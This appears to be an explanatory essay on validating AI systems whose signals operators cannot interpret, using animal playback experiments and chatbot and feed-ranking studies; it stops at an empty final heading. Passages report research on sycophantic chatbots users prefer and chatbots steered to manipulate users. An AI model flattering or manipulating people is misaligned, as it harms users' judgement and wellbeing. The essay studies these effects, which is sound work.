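# How to validate the effects of AI-generated signals that their operators cannot interpret

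## Systems whose operators see the response but cannot read the signal

The operators of some AI systems judge the systems' signals by how an audience behaves, although nobody knows what the signals convey or why they work. For example, the makers of a model that generates bird calls can hear a live bird answer without knowing what the exchange was about. A company that tunes a chatbot or an advertising model to win clicks or approval can have a similar problem, because it may not know what in the messages produced the response, even though anyone can read them. Validating such a system means checking, with evidence from its audience, that it has the effect its operator wants and does no serious harm. Biologists have worked on a version of this problem for decades by playing sounds to animals whose communication they only partly understand, and many of their methods also apply to AI.

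### A bird-call generator and a chatbot

*Leveraging AI-powered interactive playbacks to decipher rules of communication in zebra finches* (James, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) describes ZF-AIM, a model that trades calls in real time with live zebra finches, which are highly social Australian songbirds. The system is the model together with its loudspeaker. The researchers are the operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the system and is responsible for its effects. Each call the system plays is a signal, which is anything a system emits that can change a receiver's behaviour, whether a call, an image or a message. The receiver is the animal or person who hears or sees the signal, and the response is whatever the receiver observably does next, such as calling back, coming closer or falling silent.

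The researchers can measure all of that, but they cannot read the calls. In ABC News' *Can AI help us understand animals and reconnect with nature?*, the lead author, Logan James, jokes that the finches in his Montreal laboratory are "probably talking about us a little bit", and the reporter adds that what they are saying is unclear. Researchers can build a generator without knowing what the calls mean. *Towards High-Fidelity and Controllable Bioacoustic Generation via Enhanced Diffusion Learning* (2025) presents BirdDiff, a model that generates the calls of 12 kinds of bird, and scores it by statistical distance measures and classification accuracy. A generator could do well on both even if no one knew how a redshank's call affects another redshank.

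With a chatbot, the company is the operator, a reply or an advertisement is the signal, the user is the receiver, and the response is a click, a thumbs-up, a purchase or a return visit. Training on clicks or approval strengthens whatever tends to precede them, whether or not anyone knows why.

Operators rarely want the response for its own sake. A conservationist who broadcasts calls to draw birds to a safe nesting site wants them to breed there, and a landing near the loudspeaker is at most a first sign of that. Breeding is the intended effect, which is the change the operator wants to cause, stated before the test and distinct from the response used in training. Any other change the signal causes, in the receiver or in others, is a side effect. If the calls also drive a resident pair off its nest, that pair are bystanders, because the signal affected them but was not meant for them.

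### Three degrees of not being able to interpret

Operators don't know what the animal calls mean. They can read persuasive text but don't know what in it persuades the reader. When a system sends millions of personalised messages, they don't know its policy, the overall rule it uses to pick which message goes to whom.

The meanings of zebra finch calls are partly known. Work by Julie Elie of the University of California, Berkeley, has helped to identify roughly 11 types of call, which the birds use to communicate such things as hunger, danger and social conflict. She trained finches to respond to particular sounds and then analysed which ones they mixed up (Mo, 2026, *Una IA le habló a un pájaro. El pájaro le contestó*). They were more likely to confuse calls with similar meanings than calls that sounded alike (Greenwood, 2026, *AI could help humans "talk" to birds*). This is good evidence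 that the birds sort calls by meaning, and it gives an operator a rough guide to what each type means. The type alone does not establish what a call does in a particular exchange, because meaning also depends on the animal's behavioural state and surroundings (*A system for controlling vocal communication networks*).

*Behavior-Conditioned Animal Vocalization Generation* (2026) presents a model that generates calls from plain-language descriptions of behaviour and social context. The operator can at least read the instruction, but it describes the situation in human terms. Yossi Yovel, a neuroecologist at Tel Aviv University, met this limit with fruit bats. He labelled their squeaks by the situation he perceived, and an AI model helped him sort the calls into those situations by their sound. Nautilus' *AI Could Help Humans Understand Animals* (2025) quotes him as saying that "we could only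 name contexts such as feeding, sleeping, or mating", and bats may have others for which humans have no label.

Because operators can read persuasive text, they are inclined to think, mistakenly, that they understand why it works. Suppose a charity's model writes an appeal that doubles donations. The cause might be the argument, the deadline in the last line, a flattering phrase, or the appeal's brevity, and careful reading won't reveal which. A reviewer can still catch a false claim or a threat in an appeal, which nobody can do with a finch call.

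Reading messages helps least when the signal is a policy, meaning a rule for matching messages to people. An app might send ten million messages a week, each of them innocuous, while its model has come to send the warmest ones late at night to people who seem lonely. A reviewer who reads a thousand messages sees one in ten thousand, and even a reviewer who read them all would miss the pattern without also knowing who received each message and when. To find the pattern, the operator has to compare groups of receivers.

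### Why a response does not identify a message

A bird may fly towards a loudspeaker to court, to fight, to inspect a threat or to find company. Female zebra finches perform courtship displays even to videos of males. For *Urban sparrows respond to a sexually selected trait with increased aggression*, researchers played songs on the territories of 22 wild male sparrows in San Francisco, a standard way of simulating an intruder. Small birds also often approach when they hear a predator, and *When aggressiveness could be too risky* used the flight call of the grey currawong, which preys on the superb fairy-wrens that heard it. In the fieldwork for *Follow the leader?*, researchers played the contact calls of orange-fronted conures, a kind of parrot, until a passing flock landed within 50 metres.

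An operator who logged only each bird's distance from the loudspeaker could record the same value for all of these birds. Worse, a call generator trained to maximise approaches could score highly by provoking fights.

More data of the same kind does not help distinguish two messages that make the response equally likely. Let *r* be the response and *m*₁ and *m*₂ two candidate messages. Observing *r* multiplies the odds of *m*₁ against *m*₂ by the ratio P(*r* | *m*₁) / P(*r* | *m*₂). If a bird would approach 80% of the time whether it heard a rival or a companion, the ratio is 1, and even a thousand approaches do not change the odds.

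Some responses are much more informative than an approach. *Could Doctor Dolittle be an AI bot?* (Advanced Science News, 2023) describes a robotic honeybee that mimics the waggle dance, which bees use to direct others to food. Live bees then flew to the location. They would have been very unlikely to go there if the dance had conveyed something else, so the ratio is large. Dogs that live with talking buttons are an intermediate case. *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals* (Pilcher, 2026) reports that many dogs look to the door at "outside" and wag their tails at "play", whoever presses the button, so they are not only reading their owner. Critics fairly reply that this does not show what the words mean to the dog.

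People's behaviour is no easier to interpret. A person may return to an app every evening because it helps or because they cannot stop, and the visits look the same in the log. A user may give a thumbs-up because an answer is correct or because it is agreeable. A responsible operator usually most needs to know whether the person is better off, and in both examples that depends on which explanation is true.

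### Fluent exchanges that nobody can follow

Jane Lawton is Director of Impact at the Earth Species Project, a non-profit that builds AI to decode animal communication and works with the Montreal finch laboratory. In DLD News' *Can AI Unlock the Secrets of Animal Talk?*, she warned that a model might fairly soon generate novel vocalisations and hold a fluent two-way exchange with another species, while the humans running it would probably not understand the exchange. She said poachers could use such a system, as could people who want tighter control of animals in factory farms. ZF-AIM has brought such an exchange closer, although trading calls with laboratory finches is still some way short of fluent conversation. The misuses she describes don't require the operator to understand the calls, since a poacher, for example, only needs the animal to approach when the loudspeaker plays.

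*AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (Yovel and Rechavi, 2023) had already given three reasons why comprehension would lag behind. First, generative models can produce new animal signals, but it is very hard to determine the context to which a signal belongs, and people will always judge this through their own *umwelt*, the world as a species experiences it through its senses and needs. Second, researchers could let an algorithm find the contexts without human labels, but they would then have to confirm its findings in controlled experiments on the animals' responses. Such experiments are difficult, and algorithms readily pick up spurious correlations; one might, for instance, separate alarm calls from feeding calls by the background noise at the recording sites. Third, animals seem to communicate about a restricted set of matters, such as alarm and courtship, so researchers would have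 no existing signals to use for anything else.

They also proposed a test. According to ScienceAlert's summary, the machine must use the animal's own signals, use them in a variety of contexts, and get a measurable response as if it were another member of the species. The robotic honeybee meets the requirements on signals and response but works in only one context. The test does not require the human operator to understand the conversation, so a machine could in principle pass while its operator remained in the position Lawton described.

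Yovel and Rechavi argued that some of the obstacles would remain even if AI became a million times more powerful, which seems right for at least part of their list. If bees attend to one another's electric fields and nobody has recorded those fields, even a better model would have no data on them to learn from. Controlled experiments would also still need live animals, however much computing power was available.

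Three years on, *Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian, describes several field researchers who remain unconvinced by talk of translation. Stephanie King, who studies dolphins at the University of Bristol, considers the language of "cracking" or "decoding" misleading. The elephant researcher Joyce Poole finds the goal of talking to animals "kind of gimmicky". Luke Rendell of the University of St Andrews said that the hype had outpaced the science and that earlier overreach had damaged the field's credibility. Yovel is more hopeful than he was. He now chairs the Coller Dolittle Challenge, an annual prize for progress towards two-way communication, and in Tel Aviv University's *Do Zebra Finches Understand Meaning?* he sees a move from studying animal "words" to studying "sentences". Yet Elie, who won the 2026 prize, told Scientific American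 that capturing acoustic differences is not enough without information about what the animals are doing. These researchers differ on how far decoding will get, but none of them offers operators a translation they can rely on now, so the evidence has to come from experiments on receivers.

The standard method is the playback experiment, in which researchers present a recorded or synthetic signal to receivers and measure their behaviour. The sound may be natural, altered or wholly artificial, as *Directional speakers as a tool for animal vocal communication studies* explains. It is usually fixed in advance, but in interactive playback each signal depends on what the receiver has just done. After Laela Sayigh of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution and her team identified 20 new whistles that several bottlenose dolphins shared, they broadcast whistles underwater and used drones to observe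 the animals from above. Researchers also need a comparison signal, because an animal that reacts equally to both sounds may be reacting to any sudden sound. The fairy-wrens, for example, heard the song of the willie wagtail, a harmless neighbour, as well as the currawong's call. A well-run playback experiment can establish that a particular sound changed a particular behaviour, but researchers must still infer the sound's meaning to the animal from the pattern of such results.

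### What differs when the receivers are people

Researchers can ask people questions, which they cannot do with animals. For an app that someone opens every evening, the obvious first question is "Would you rather have spent that hour differently?" People can also consent to a trial, refuse it or leave halfway, whereas someone must decide on an animal's behalf. But asking for consent can affect the measurement, since a person who knows that a message is an experiment in persuasion may respond to it differently.

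Larger samples give more precise estimates and reveal rarer side effects. If half of 22 sparrows respond, the standard error of that proportion is about 11 percentage points; if half of a million users respond, it is 0.05 points. A side effect that affects one receiver in 10,000 would almost certainly not appear among 22 birds. It would appear about a hundred times among a million people, but the operator would detect it only by measuring the right outcome.

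However, people adapt in ways that are hard to anticipate. Animals adapt too, so the sparrow researchers left at least 48 hours between trials on the same male. But people also discuss their experiences with each other, learn to recognise an advertiser's tricks, and may click or praise strategically once they realise that their reactions shape what they see next.

Users also misreport, because they forget, give the answer that makes them look sensible, and often do not know why they did something. A chatbot that its operator has tuned for approval can also influence the opinion that the user later gives of it. A self-report is therefore one more response to the signal, but it is useful because the operator can compare it with the user's behaviour. For example, a user who returns daily and says that she wishes she did not has given the operator information that neither her visits nor a satisfaction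 score would contain.

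## Stating the intended effect and choosing what to measure

An aim such as "attract terns to the safe island" is compatible with almost any result. If forty birds land and fly off the next morning, the operator can still call it a promising start. To find out whether the calls work, the operator has to turn the aim into a prediction that could prove false and write it down before the first broadcast, because anyone who looks through enough measurements afterwards will usually find something that improved.

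### From an aim to a prediction that can fail

A usable prediction specifies who should change, in what way, by how much and by when, and which result would count against it. For the terns, the prediction might be that by 30 June, islands with the calls will have on average at least ten more nests with eggs than similar islands without them. This commits the operator to count nests with eggs instead of landings, to do so by a date late enough for the terns to have laid, and to compare islands with and without the calls.

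Whether the trial supports the prediction depends on the threshold of ten nests. Let Δ be the true difference in nests per island, and let ten be the smallest difference that would justify the cost of the project. Suppose the trial gives a 95% confidence interval for Δ (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 2 to 7. The calls very probably attract some breeding birds, but the prediction of at least ten more nests has failed. An interval of 12 to 20 would support the prediction, and one of 4 to 16 would be inconclusive. An operator who asked only whether the calls had "an effect" would count all three results as successes.

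The measurement date matters because an early benefit may not last. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a trial of a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a breakup, with a control group that only filled in surveys. Straight after the session, 61.7% of the chatbot users said they had had a sudden insight, against 19.3% of the controls. Among those who answered seven days later, the figures were 55.7% and 22.8%. An absorbing conversation could by itself produce the difference straight after the session, so the later difference is better evidence, though having an insight is not the same as feeling less distress. The prediction should also specify how the operator will count people who drop out. The same-day figures came from the 94 chatbot users and 109 controls who finished the post-session survey, and people who find a session upsetting may be more likely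 to quit.

A precise prediction can be informative even when it fails. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for people with the latest posts from the accounts they followed. One of their preregistered hypotheses was that the algorithm's choices would leave readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious, because platforms keep the algorithms that bring users back. Readers reported more of all four emotions. Happiness rose by 0.12 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely the ratings vary) and anger by 0.27. If the team had predicted only that readers would feel happier, they could have reported a success.

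### Four kinds of measure

The operator needs to measure the intended effect, any side effects and the trained response, and to test rival explanations. The trained response is whatever the system's makers tuned it to produce, so a rise in that response shows only that the tuning worked. Testing rival explanations requires observations that would come out differently if receivers were responding for some other reason.

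| | Calls at a nesting site | Chatbot tuned for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained response | Landings near the loudspeaker | Thumbs-up |
| Intended effect | Nests with eggs by 30 June | User's problem still solved a week later |
| Rival explanations | Attacks on the loudspeaker; landings when it plays an unrelated sound | Thumbs-up for answers that are agreeable but wrong |
| Side effects | Resident pairs that abandon their nests | Less time with friends |

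Rival explanations are the easiest of these to forget. McGregor (2000), in *Playback experiments*, a guide to designing them, warns that the further a response lies from the effect of interest, the more alternative explanations it allows. Biologists often treat the time a female spends near a male or his image as evidence that she prefers him. But she may stay near one image only because the other frightens her. Female Siamese fighting fish develop vertical bars when they are ready to mate, so the time a female spends near a male while showing the bars is much better evidence of mate choice than the total time she spends near him.

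Even a measure that seems close to the intended effect can miss something important. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) examined how the speed and presentation of a chatbot's answers affected its users. Extra waiting had no detectable effect on users' preference votes for answers they watched being written, but long waits made users less likely to keep asking questions. Users also judged answers more harshly when they appeared all at once than when the same answers appeared gradually. An operator who looked only at votes would have adjusted the display without learning that slow answers were discouraging further questions.

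### Thirty-six calls from one whale

An exchange with a humpback whale called Twain shows what a count of responses can leave out. On 18 August 2021, McCowan, Hubbard and colleagues recorded a "whup", which biologists think is a contact call, from a scattered group of nine humpbacks that included Twain in Frederick Sound, Alaska. The next day they broadcast only that recording, repeatedly, through an underwater loudspeaker for 20 minutes (*Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence*, 2023). Twain first answered after the third broadcast, and from then on the two operators timed each broadcast according to her calls.

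The researchers played the call 38 times and recorded 36 whups from Twain, who stayed within 100 metres of the boat. Thirty-three of the whups came before the broadcasts ended and three came after. They heard none in the control periods before and after the playback, so the experiment was very successful if measured by the number of replies.

Checking the tally for a decline would not have given any warning either. James Crutchfield, who ran the loudspeaker with McCowan, co-wrote a separate account, *Twainspotting* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2023). It counts 36 broadcasts instead of 38 and lists the time of every call. By its timings, Twain called 17 times in the first half of the playback, which had 20 broadcasts, and 15 times in the second half, which had 16, so her calls per broadcast rose slightly.

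Meanwhile, four observers on the upper deck watched the whale's breathing, heading and distance. The researchers had not told them when the call was playing. The observers' records divide the exchange into three phases. During "engagement", Twain's breaths at the surface were unremarkable. During "agitation", she gave three wheezy or forced blows, which biologists associate with excitement or agitation in humpbacks. During "disengagement", she turned away and left. The timing of her calls fits these phases. The gaps between her calls were shortest during engagement. Her delay was also 9.9 times more likely to match the delay before the preceding broadcast during engagement than during agitation.

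The two people at the controls could not see any of this, much like an automated system that receives only replies, and they kept playing the call through the agitation phase. If the intended effect was a willing exchange, the blows were evidence against it, and that evidence was missing from the replies.

That evidence is only suggestive. Three blows are not many, and McCowan and colleagues describe the whale as certainly excited but only possibly agitated. The observers' blinding was imperfect because, as Crutchfield and Jurgens acknowledge, the sea was quiet and the loudspeaker was close. The observations also don't show that the broadcasts caused the change. The researchers could vary only the timing, and they suspect that this frustrated or bored her, but a whale that was going to move on after 20 minutes anyway might have behaved similarly. Crutchfield had also, understandably, extended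 the playback from the agreed 10 minutes to 20 once the whale came close. When an operator prolongs a trial because the receiver is responding, the number of responses depends partly on the operator's decision to continue.

It is also unclear what Twain was responding to. In Scientific American's *Can 'Conversations' with Whales Teach Us to Talk with Aliens?*, the marine biologist Peter Tyack points out that whales, like many animals, adjust the timing of their calls to avoid overlapping with another caller. That could explain her timing even if she had no wish to converse. The recording may have been of Twain herself, or of a whale she knew. The loudspeaker reproduced the low frequencies so badly that she may have taken the call for a young whale's. Playing her a stranger's call, or the same call through a better loudspeaker, would help distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers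 had tried neither.

One whale's replies to one exemplar, a single recording used to represent a whole class of calls, cannot establish that humpbacks answer whups. On other days the team broadcast whups from 15 archived recordings and got no interaction. Treating Twain's 36 replies as 36 independent pieces of evidence about humpbacks would be an error called pseudoreplication. The researchers repeated one of their analyses on 1,000 randomised versions of the data, which makes chance an unlikely explanation of the pattern within this exchange but does not show whether other whales would respond the same way. McCowan called the work "very preliminary" and said the idea was to go back and replicate it.

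### How many responses to record, and how to read silence

Except in a pilot study, McGregor advises against measuring everything, though Twain's case might suggest doing so. He recommends choosing each measure for a reason given in advance. Testing more measures makes a false positive more likely. If a signal has no effect and the operator tests *k* independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^*k*. For ten measures that is 40%, and for twenty it is 64%. Statistical corrections reduce this risk, but they also reduce power, which matters less with a large sample. Milli and colleagues tested 26 outcomes, but they had listed them beforehand, and every result that passed the usual 5% threshold also survived a strict correction for multiple tests. An operator with a sample of only 22 sparrows could not expect results to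 survive such a correction.

Sometimes several measures need to be combined. For example, some females may approach a male's image while others display to it, and both have responded. McGregor recommends principal components analysis, a standard technique that replaces correlated measures with a few uncorrelated combinations and takes the weights from the data. He sees no merit in an index with made-up weights, such as an aggression score equal to 2 × time fighting − 0.75 × time feeding. A bird that fights for 10 seconds and never feeds scores 20, and so does a bird that fights for 16 seconds and feeds for 16. If the 0.75 is changed to 1, the second bird scores only 16, so an arbitrary weight determines whether the two birds rank as equally aggressive.

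An operator who uses principal components gets the combinations of measures that vary most among receivers, which may not be the ones that matter most. Side effects are better kept out of any composite, since a large gain in clicks could otherwise hide a small rise in distress.

McGregor gives three explanations, other than equivalence, for finding no difference in how receivers respond to two signals. First, the measure may be too insensitive. One of the Twain team's two underwater microphones missed replies that the other picked up, so with only the worse-placed microphone, the team would have recorded some real replies as silence. Second, the receivers may notice the difference but have reason to respond in the same way, as when a territorial male attacks every intruder at full strength. Ratings can reach a similar ceiling. In the breakup trial, mean ease-of-use scores were 6.51 and 6.37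 on a questionnaire that normally runs to 7, which left little room for a difference to appear. Third, the receivers may not perceive the difference at all, perhaps because the equipment has removed it.

The lack of a recorded response to the 15 archived whups has several possible explanations. Humpbacks may ignore strangers, they may not have recognised a whup without its low notes, or they may have responded in a way that nobody recorded. A pilot trial with a signal already known to produce a response would have narrowed this down by showing whether the equipment and measures could detect one.

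### Scores computed without a live animal

Trials on animals are slow, so developers of call generators usually start with scores that a computer can calculate. *Behavior-Conditioned Animal Vocalization Generation*, a paper on producing calls from written descriptions, reports an unusually thorough set of these scores, based on 31,191 recordings from six species, sorted into 42 call types. The researchers trained a classifier on real calls and then used it to identify the type of each generated call. It correctly identified 62.0% of generated calls, compared with 88.5% of real calls and 17.9% of calls generated before the researchers adapted the generator to animal sounds. They also calculated the Fréchet audio distance, which compares the statistical distribution of acoustic features in two sets of sounds and is lower when the sets are more alike. The distance was 1.22 between generated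 and real calls, and 0.23 between two sets of real calls.

These scores are useful for quickly rejecting bad generators. The classifier recognised 75.8% of the generated zebra finch calls, not far below its 85.6% for real ones, but only 40.5% of the generated goat calls, compared with 83.0% of real ones. A developer could reasonably improve the goat calls before testing them on goats. The scores can also show that the written description controls the output. When the researchers replaced a description with one for a different call type of the same species, the classifier's probability for the new type rose in 85% of cases.

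No animal heard any of these calls, and the researchers say that their results support a response to the requested call type "rather than direct behavioral understanding". A language model wrote the descriptions from summaries of the scientific literature, and the researchers matched each one to a group of recordings of the same type, without knowing what the individual animals had been doing. Even a perfect score would mean only that the generated calls fit categories that people had already drawn up. The classifier might use features that goats ignore, or leave out one that matters to them.

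A bad score does not rule out a response either. Crutchfield and Jurgens measured how far the loudspeaker's version of the whup was from Twain's own calls. The gap was about as large as that between pink noise, weighted towards low frequencies, and blue noise, weighted towards high ones. Twain answered the broadcast for a quarter of an hour, although it was a terrible imitation by that measure.

Scores calculated from text have the same weakness. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people said whether they would prefer to chat with an AI or a human, then chatted with one or the other. A language model's empathy ratings did not differ significantly between the AI's replies to people who had wanted an AI and its replies to people who had wanted a human. Yet those who had got their choice felt that they had received more empathy. No analysis of the replies alone could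 have found this difference, because it was in how people received them.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

Milli and colleagues tested whether the posts people engage with are the ones they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as replies, reposts and time spent looking. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to be shown posts like it.

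Overall, readers rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 SD higher than the recent posts, but for political posts they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 SD lower. Those political choices also contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD) and left readers feeling worse about those opponents (−0.17 SD). These effects are small, but the measures clearly disagree. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, so time spent would have been a poor guide to whether people wanted the political posts they got.

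The obvious remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want, which the researchers simulated by re-sorting each person's roughly 20 posts. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, mostly because they included fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The new ranking is therefore an improvement if the intended effect is to satisfy readers, but the case for it is much weaker if the aim is to make the public less hostile. Twenty posts per person, half of them picked for engagement, is a small pool to judge from, though.

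*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar conflict and suggests a cause. It compares the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to match their stated values (a mean correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted tended to go against them (−0.15). In a replication, the correlation for promoted posts was slightly positive for Republicans and still negative for Democrats. Likes and reposts fitted people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did, presumably because people often reply to argue. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, which is another example of McGregor's arbitrary index, on a platform with hundreds of millions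 of users. This weighting could plausibly explain the conflict, but the evidence comes from only 961 likes, reposts and replies, and the researchers say that the explanation still needs a causal test.

Both studies captured people's feeds at a single moment. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month comparison of an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, and a feed that demoted toxic posts and the most prolific posters. Weekly surveys measured partisan animosity and people's experience of the platform. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and because the researchers had measured enjoyment separately, they could show that it did so without making the platform less enjoyable.

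### When a self-report corrects behaviour and when it misleads

Milli and colleagues asked a question that people can answer well, because a reader who has just seen a post knows whether she wants more like it. Self-reports work best in cases like this, where the question is specific, the experience is recent and the behaviour could easily have been a reflex.

They are less reliable when the signal itself produces a feeling that affects the answer. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to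 talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This preference is good evidence if the operator wants people to enjoy a conversation, but nearly irrelevant if the operator wants to give good advice. The researchers also found that sycophantic AI made interacting with other humans feel more effortful and less satisfying, which a choice made after a few minutes of conversation could not reveal.

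People also cannot report what they have no means of observing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) asked participants whether the chatbot's main priority had been to help them make the best decision for themselves. The researchers had steered the chatbots to study manipulation. Average agreement ranged from 2.73 to 3.82 on a five-point scale across six combinations of topic and type of steering, and it was above the midpoint in four. A skilled manipulator will score well on that question. Participants could have said whether they felt hurried or changed their minds, but finding out whether the chatbot had served their interests would require comparing their decisions with those of people who had not talked to it.

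Behaviour and self-report will sometimes conflict, and the operator should decide beforehand what to conclude if they do. Suppose that daily visits to a companion app rise by 20% while more users say they wish they spent less time on it. If the written prediction concerns users' wellbeing, that result counts against the app. Without a written prediction, whoever is responsible for growth will probably cite the rise in visits as evidence of success.

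## Deciding whether a trial may be run and measuring the harm it could do

Before the operator tests a written prediction by exposing receivers to the signal, someone must decide whether the trial should be run at all. A generated call may be an alarm, a challenge to a rival or an imitation of a relative's voice, and playing it to an animal to find out exposes the animal to any harm the call can cause.

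Reviewers can screen out cruel or false text, but harm from a message's timing, repetition or choice of recipient appears only after exposure, so the operator has to use the effects of similar past signals to estimate the risk. The evidence for those effects is uneven, since one of the most alarming cases is little more than an anecdote and a less dramatic one is supported by DNA tests.

### Distress and lost time

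PBS's *The Depths of Animal Grief*, an extract from a book by Carl Safina, describes a researcher who played the call of an elephant that had died from a loudspeaker hidden in a thicket. The elephant's family called wildly and looked all around, and the dead elephant's daughter went on calling for days. The researchers never did it again. They knew whose call they were playing, but a model trained on a herd's recordings might imitate a dead member without its operator realising, especially if nobody had kept track of which elephants were still alive.

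The story is plausible but poorly documented. Safina's account names no researcher, place or date. Mongabay called it a "documented case" in February 2026, but its retelling uses nearly the same words and adds no independent support. Another elephant playback had a milder result. Colorado State University's *Elephants have names for each other like people do, new study shows* (2024) reports that elephants responded energetically to recordings of friends and relatives calling to them. In the researchers' view, the elephants were "probably temporarily confused" and then dismissed the episode. An operator who knew only that a sound was an elephant's call could not have predicted which of these reactions would follow.

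Lost time and energy are easier to measure. Birdwatchers often play a bird's song to draw it out of cover, and a tour group may keep this up for more than an hour. *Simulated Birdwatchers’ Playback Affects the Behavior of Two Tropical Birds* (Harris and Haskell, 2013) describes an experiment that imitated a fairly considerate birdwatcher. At a reserve in Ecuador, Harris played five minutes of unfamiliar song to 24 groups of plain-tailed wrens and 12 groups of rufous antpittas, and counted their calls over the next hour. He also counted their calls after five minutes of background noise, to allow for the disturbance that he and the loudspeaker caused. The wrens sang more duets after the song than after the noise, and the antpittas called more overall. Singing uses energy, and a bird answering what it takes for an intruder has less time to feed.

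Harris then played song to five of the wren groups every day for 20 days. Their responses were weakening by day 5 and had almost disappeared after about day 12, and one group built a nest roughly 10 metres from where the loudspeaker stood. This could mean that regular playback soon does the birds very little harm, but Harris and Haskell also raise the possibility that the birds had become slower to confront real rivals. The study is good evidence that playback changes behaviour, but it is weak evidence about harm because it did not measure survival or breeding and had no control for the daily playbacks.

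### A song contest that cost males their offspring

Much better evidence of harm comes from black-capped chickadees, small North American songbirds whose males form a hierarchy in winter flocks. Females paired with high-ranking males rarely have young by other males. In *The reproductive choices of eavesdropping female black-capped chickadees, Poecile atricapillus*, Mennill, Boag and Ratcliffe (2003) examined what happened after territorial males sang against a simulated rival, in an experiment the team had first reported in 2002.

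The rival was a loudspeaker that answered each of the male's songs with ordinary chickadee song. In the aggressive version, the reply began before the male finished and matched his pitch to within 50 hertz. In the submissive version, it came about 1.5 seconds after he finished and was 300 to 400 hertz higher. Each male faced the rival for at most six minutes on each of two mornings, early in his mate's fertile period.

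The researchers later used DNA to identify the nestlings' fathers. Of the 23 high-ranking males that had heard aggressive playback, 11 had lost paternity of at least one nestling to another male, compared with only 1 of the 10 that had heard submissive playback. The share of young fathered by other males was also higher after aggressive playback than in the nests of 26 high-ranking males that had heard no playback (P = 0.02). These are small samples from one population, and the comparison with submissive playback was only just significant (P = 0.04), but lost paternity is much firmer evidence of harm than an approach or a call.

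The loudspeaker was challenging the males, and their mates were bystanders. The females had apparently listened to the contests and lowered their opinion of males that seemed to lose, although Mennill and colleagues could not rule out an unnoticed change in the males. The researchers compared the high-ranking males that lost paternity after aggressive playback with those that did not, and found no reliable difference in how close they came to the loudspeaker, how often they flew or how much they sang, so an operator who logged only these responses would have had no reason to suspect harm.

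Pooling high- and low-ranking males would also have hidden much of the effect. Across both ranks, 14 of 29 males (48%) lost paternity after aggressive playback and 8 of 27 (30%) after submissive playback, a gap that chance could easily produce. Among high-ranking males alone, the figures were 48% and 10%. Low-ranking males showed no clear difference, with 3 of 6 losing paternity after aggressive playback and 7 of 17 after submissive playback.

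This case is especially relevant to AI that exchanges calls with animals in real time. The two rivals sang the same kind of song and differed only in timing and pitch. If interruptions made males sing more, a model trained to keep them singing might learn to interrupt, unintentionally simulating the aggressive rival.

### Songs that outlast the loudspeaker

Some animals learn their calls from one another, so a signal can remain in a population after the operator has switched it off. Mennill, Doucet and colleagues (2018), in *Wild Birds Learn Songs from Experimental Vocal Tutors*, showed this with Savannah sparrows on Kent Island, off eastern Canada. Between 2013 and 2018 they used 40 loudspeakers to broadcast sparrow songs containing phrases that nobody had recorded there in three decades. Thirty wild birds learned the new songs from the loudspeakers. Four more learned them from those birds,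 long after the loudspeakers had stopped playing them. Once a sparrow had settled on a song in its first breeding season, it kept that song for life.

The age at which the birds heard a song mattered more than how often they heard it. Based on how often the loudspeakers played and live birds sang, the researchers would have expected slightly more than half of the 54 males they had banded as nestlings to learn a broadcast song, but only 18 did. In the part of the study that varied the timing, 19 of the 21 birds that learned a broadcast song picked one that was played both in the summer they hatched and in the following spring. A short playback at another time of year would presumably carry less risk.

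Mennill and colleagues also looked for harm. The birds with new songs all held territories, all but one attracted a mate, and they lived about as long as the other birds. The researchers found no trace of the songs on the two nearest islands. But they had chosen a common species and an isolated population, and had altered the songs only subtly, so their result is limited evidence that broadcasting wholly artificial calls to a rare species would be safe.

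Humpback whales might spread a new sound much further. *Global cultural evolutionary model of humpback whale song* reports that the west Australian population's song appeared among east Australian whales in the mid-1990s and completely replaced their own within two years. Biologists suspect that a few visiting whales brought it. They call this a "song revolution", to distinguish it from the usual slow change in humpback song (*Cultural Transmission, Evolution, and Revolution in Vocal Displays*). The replacement is strong evidence that humpback culture can change quickly, but much weaker evidence that a loudspeaker could change it, since a visiting whale can sing among the others for far longer than most playbacks last.

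### Calls as lures

Wild Animal Initiative's *AI is learning to talk to wild animals* (2025) raises the possibility that tour operators could use AI-generated calls to lure whales towards noisy boats, and that fishing crews could use them to lure fish into nets. It also quotes the ethicist Leonie Bossert, who fears that the technology could make poaching and hunting more efficient. The article calls such applications "entirely speculative", which is fair for AI, but hunters have used duck calls for generations and birdwatchers already lure shy birds with recordings. A model that produced more attractive calls, or calls that worked on species that now ignore recordings, would extend these practices.

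This risk differs from the others because a well-run trial does not reduce it. A careful conservation team could show that its calls attract terns without harming them, publish the model, and so give a trapper a tested lure. The operator has to decide before the trial who will get the model and the recordings if the calls work.

### Whether to talk back at all

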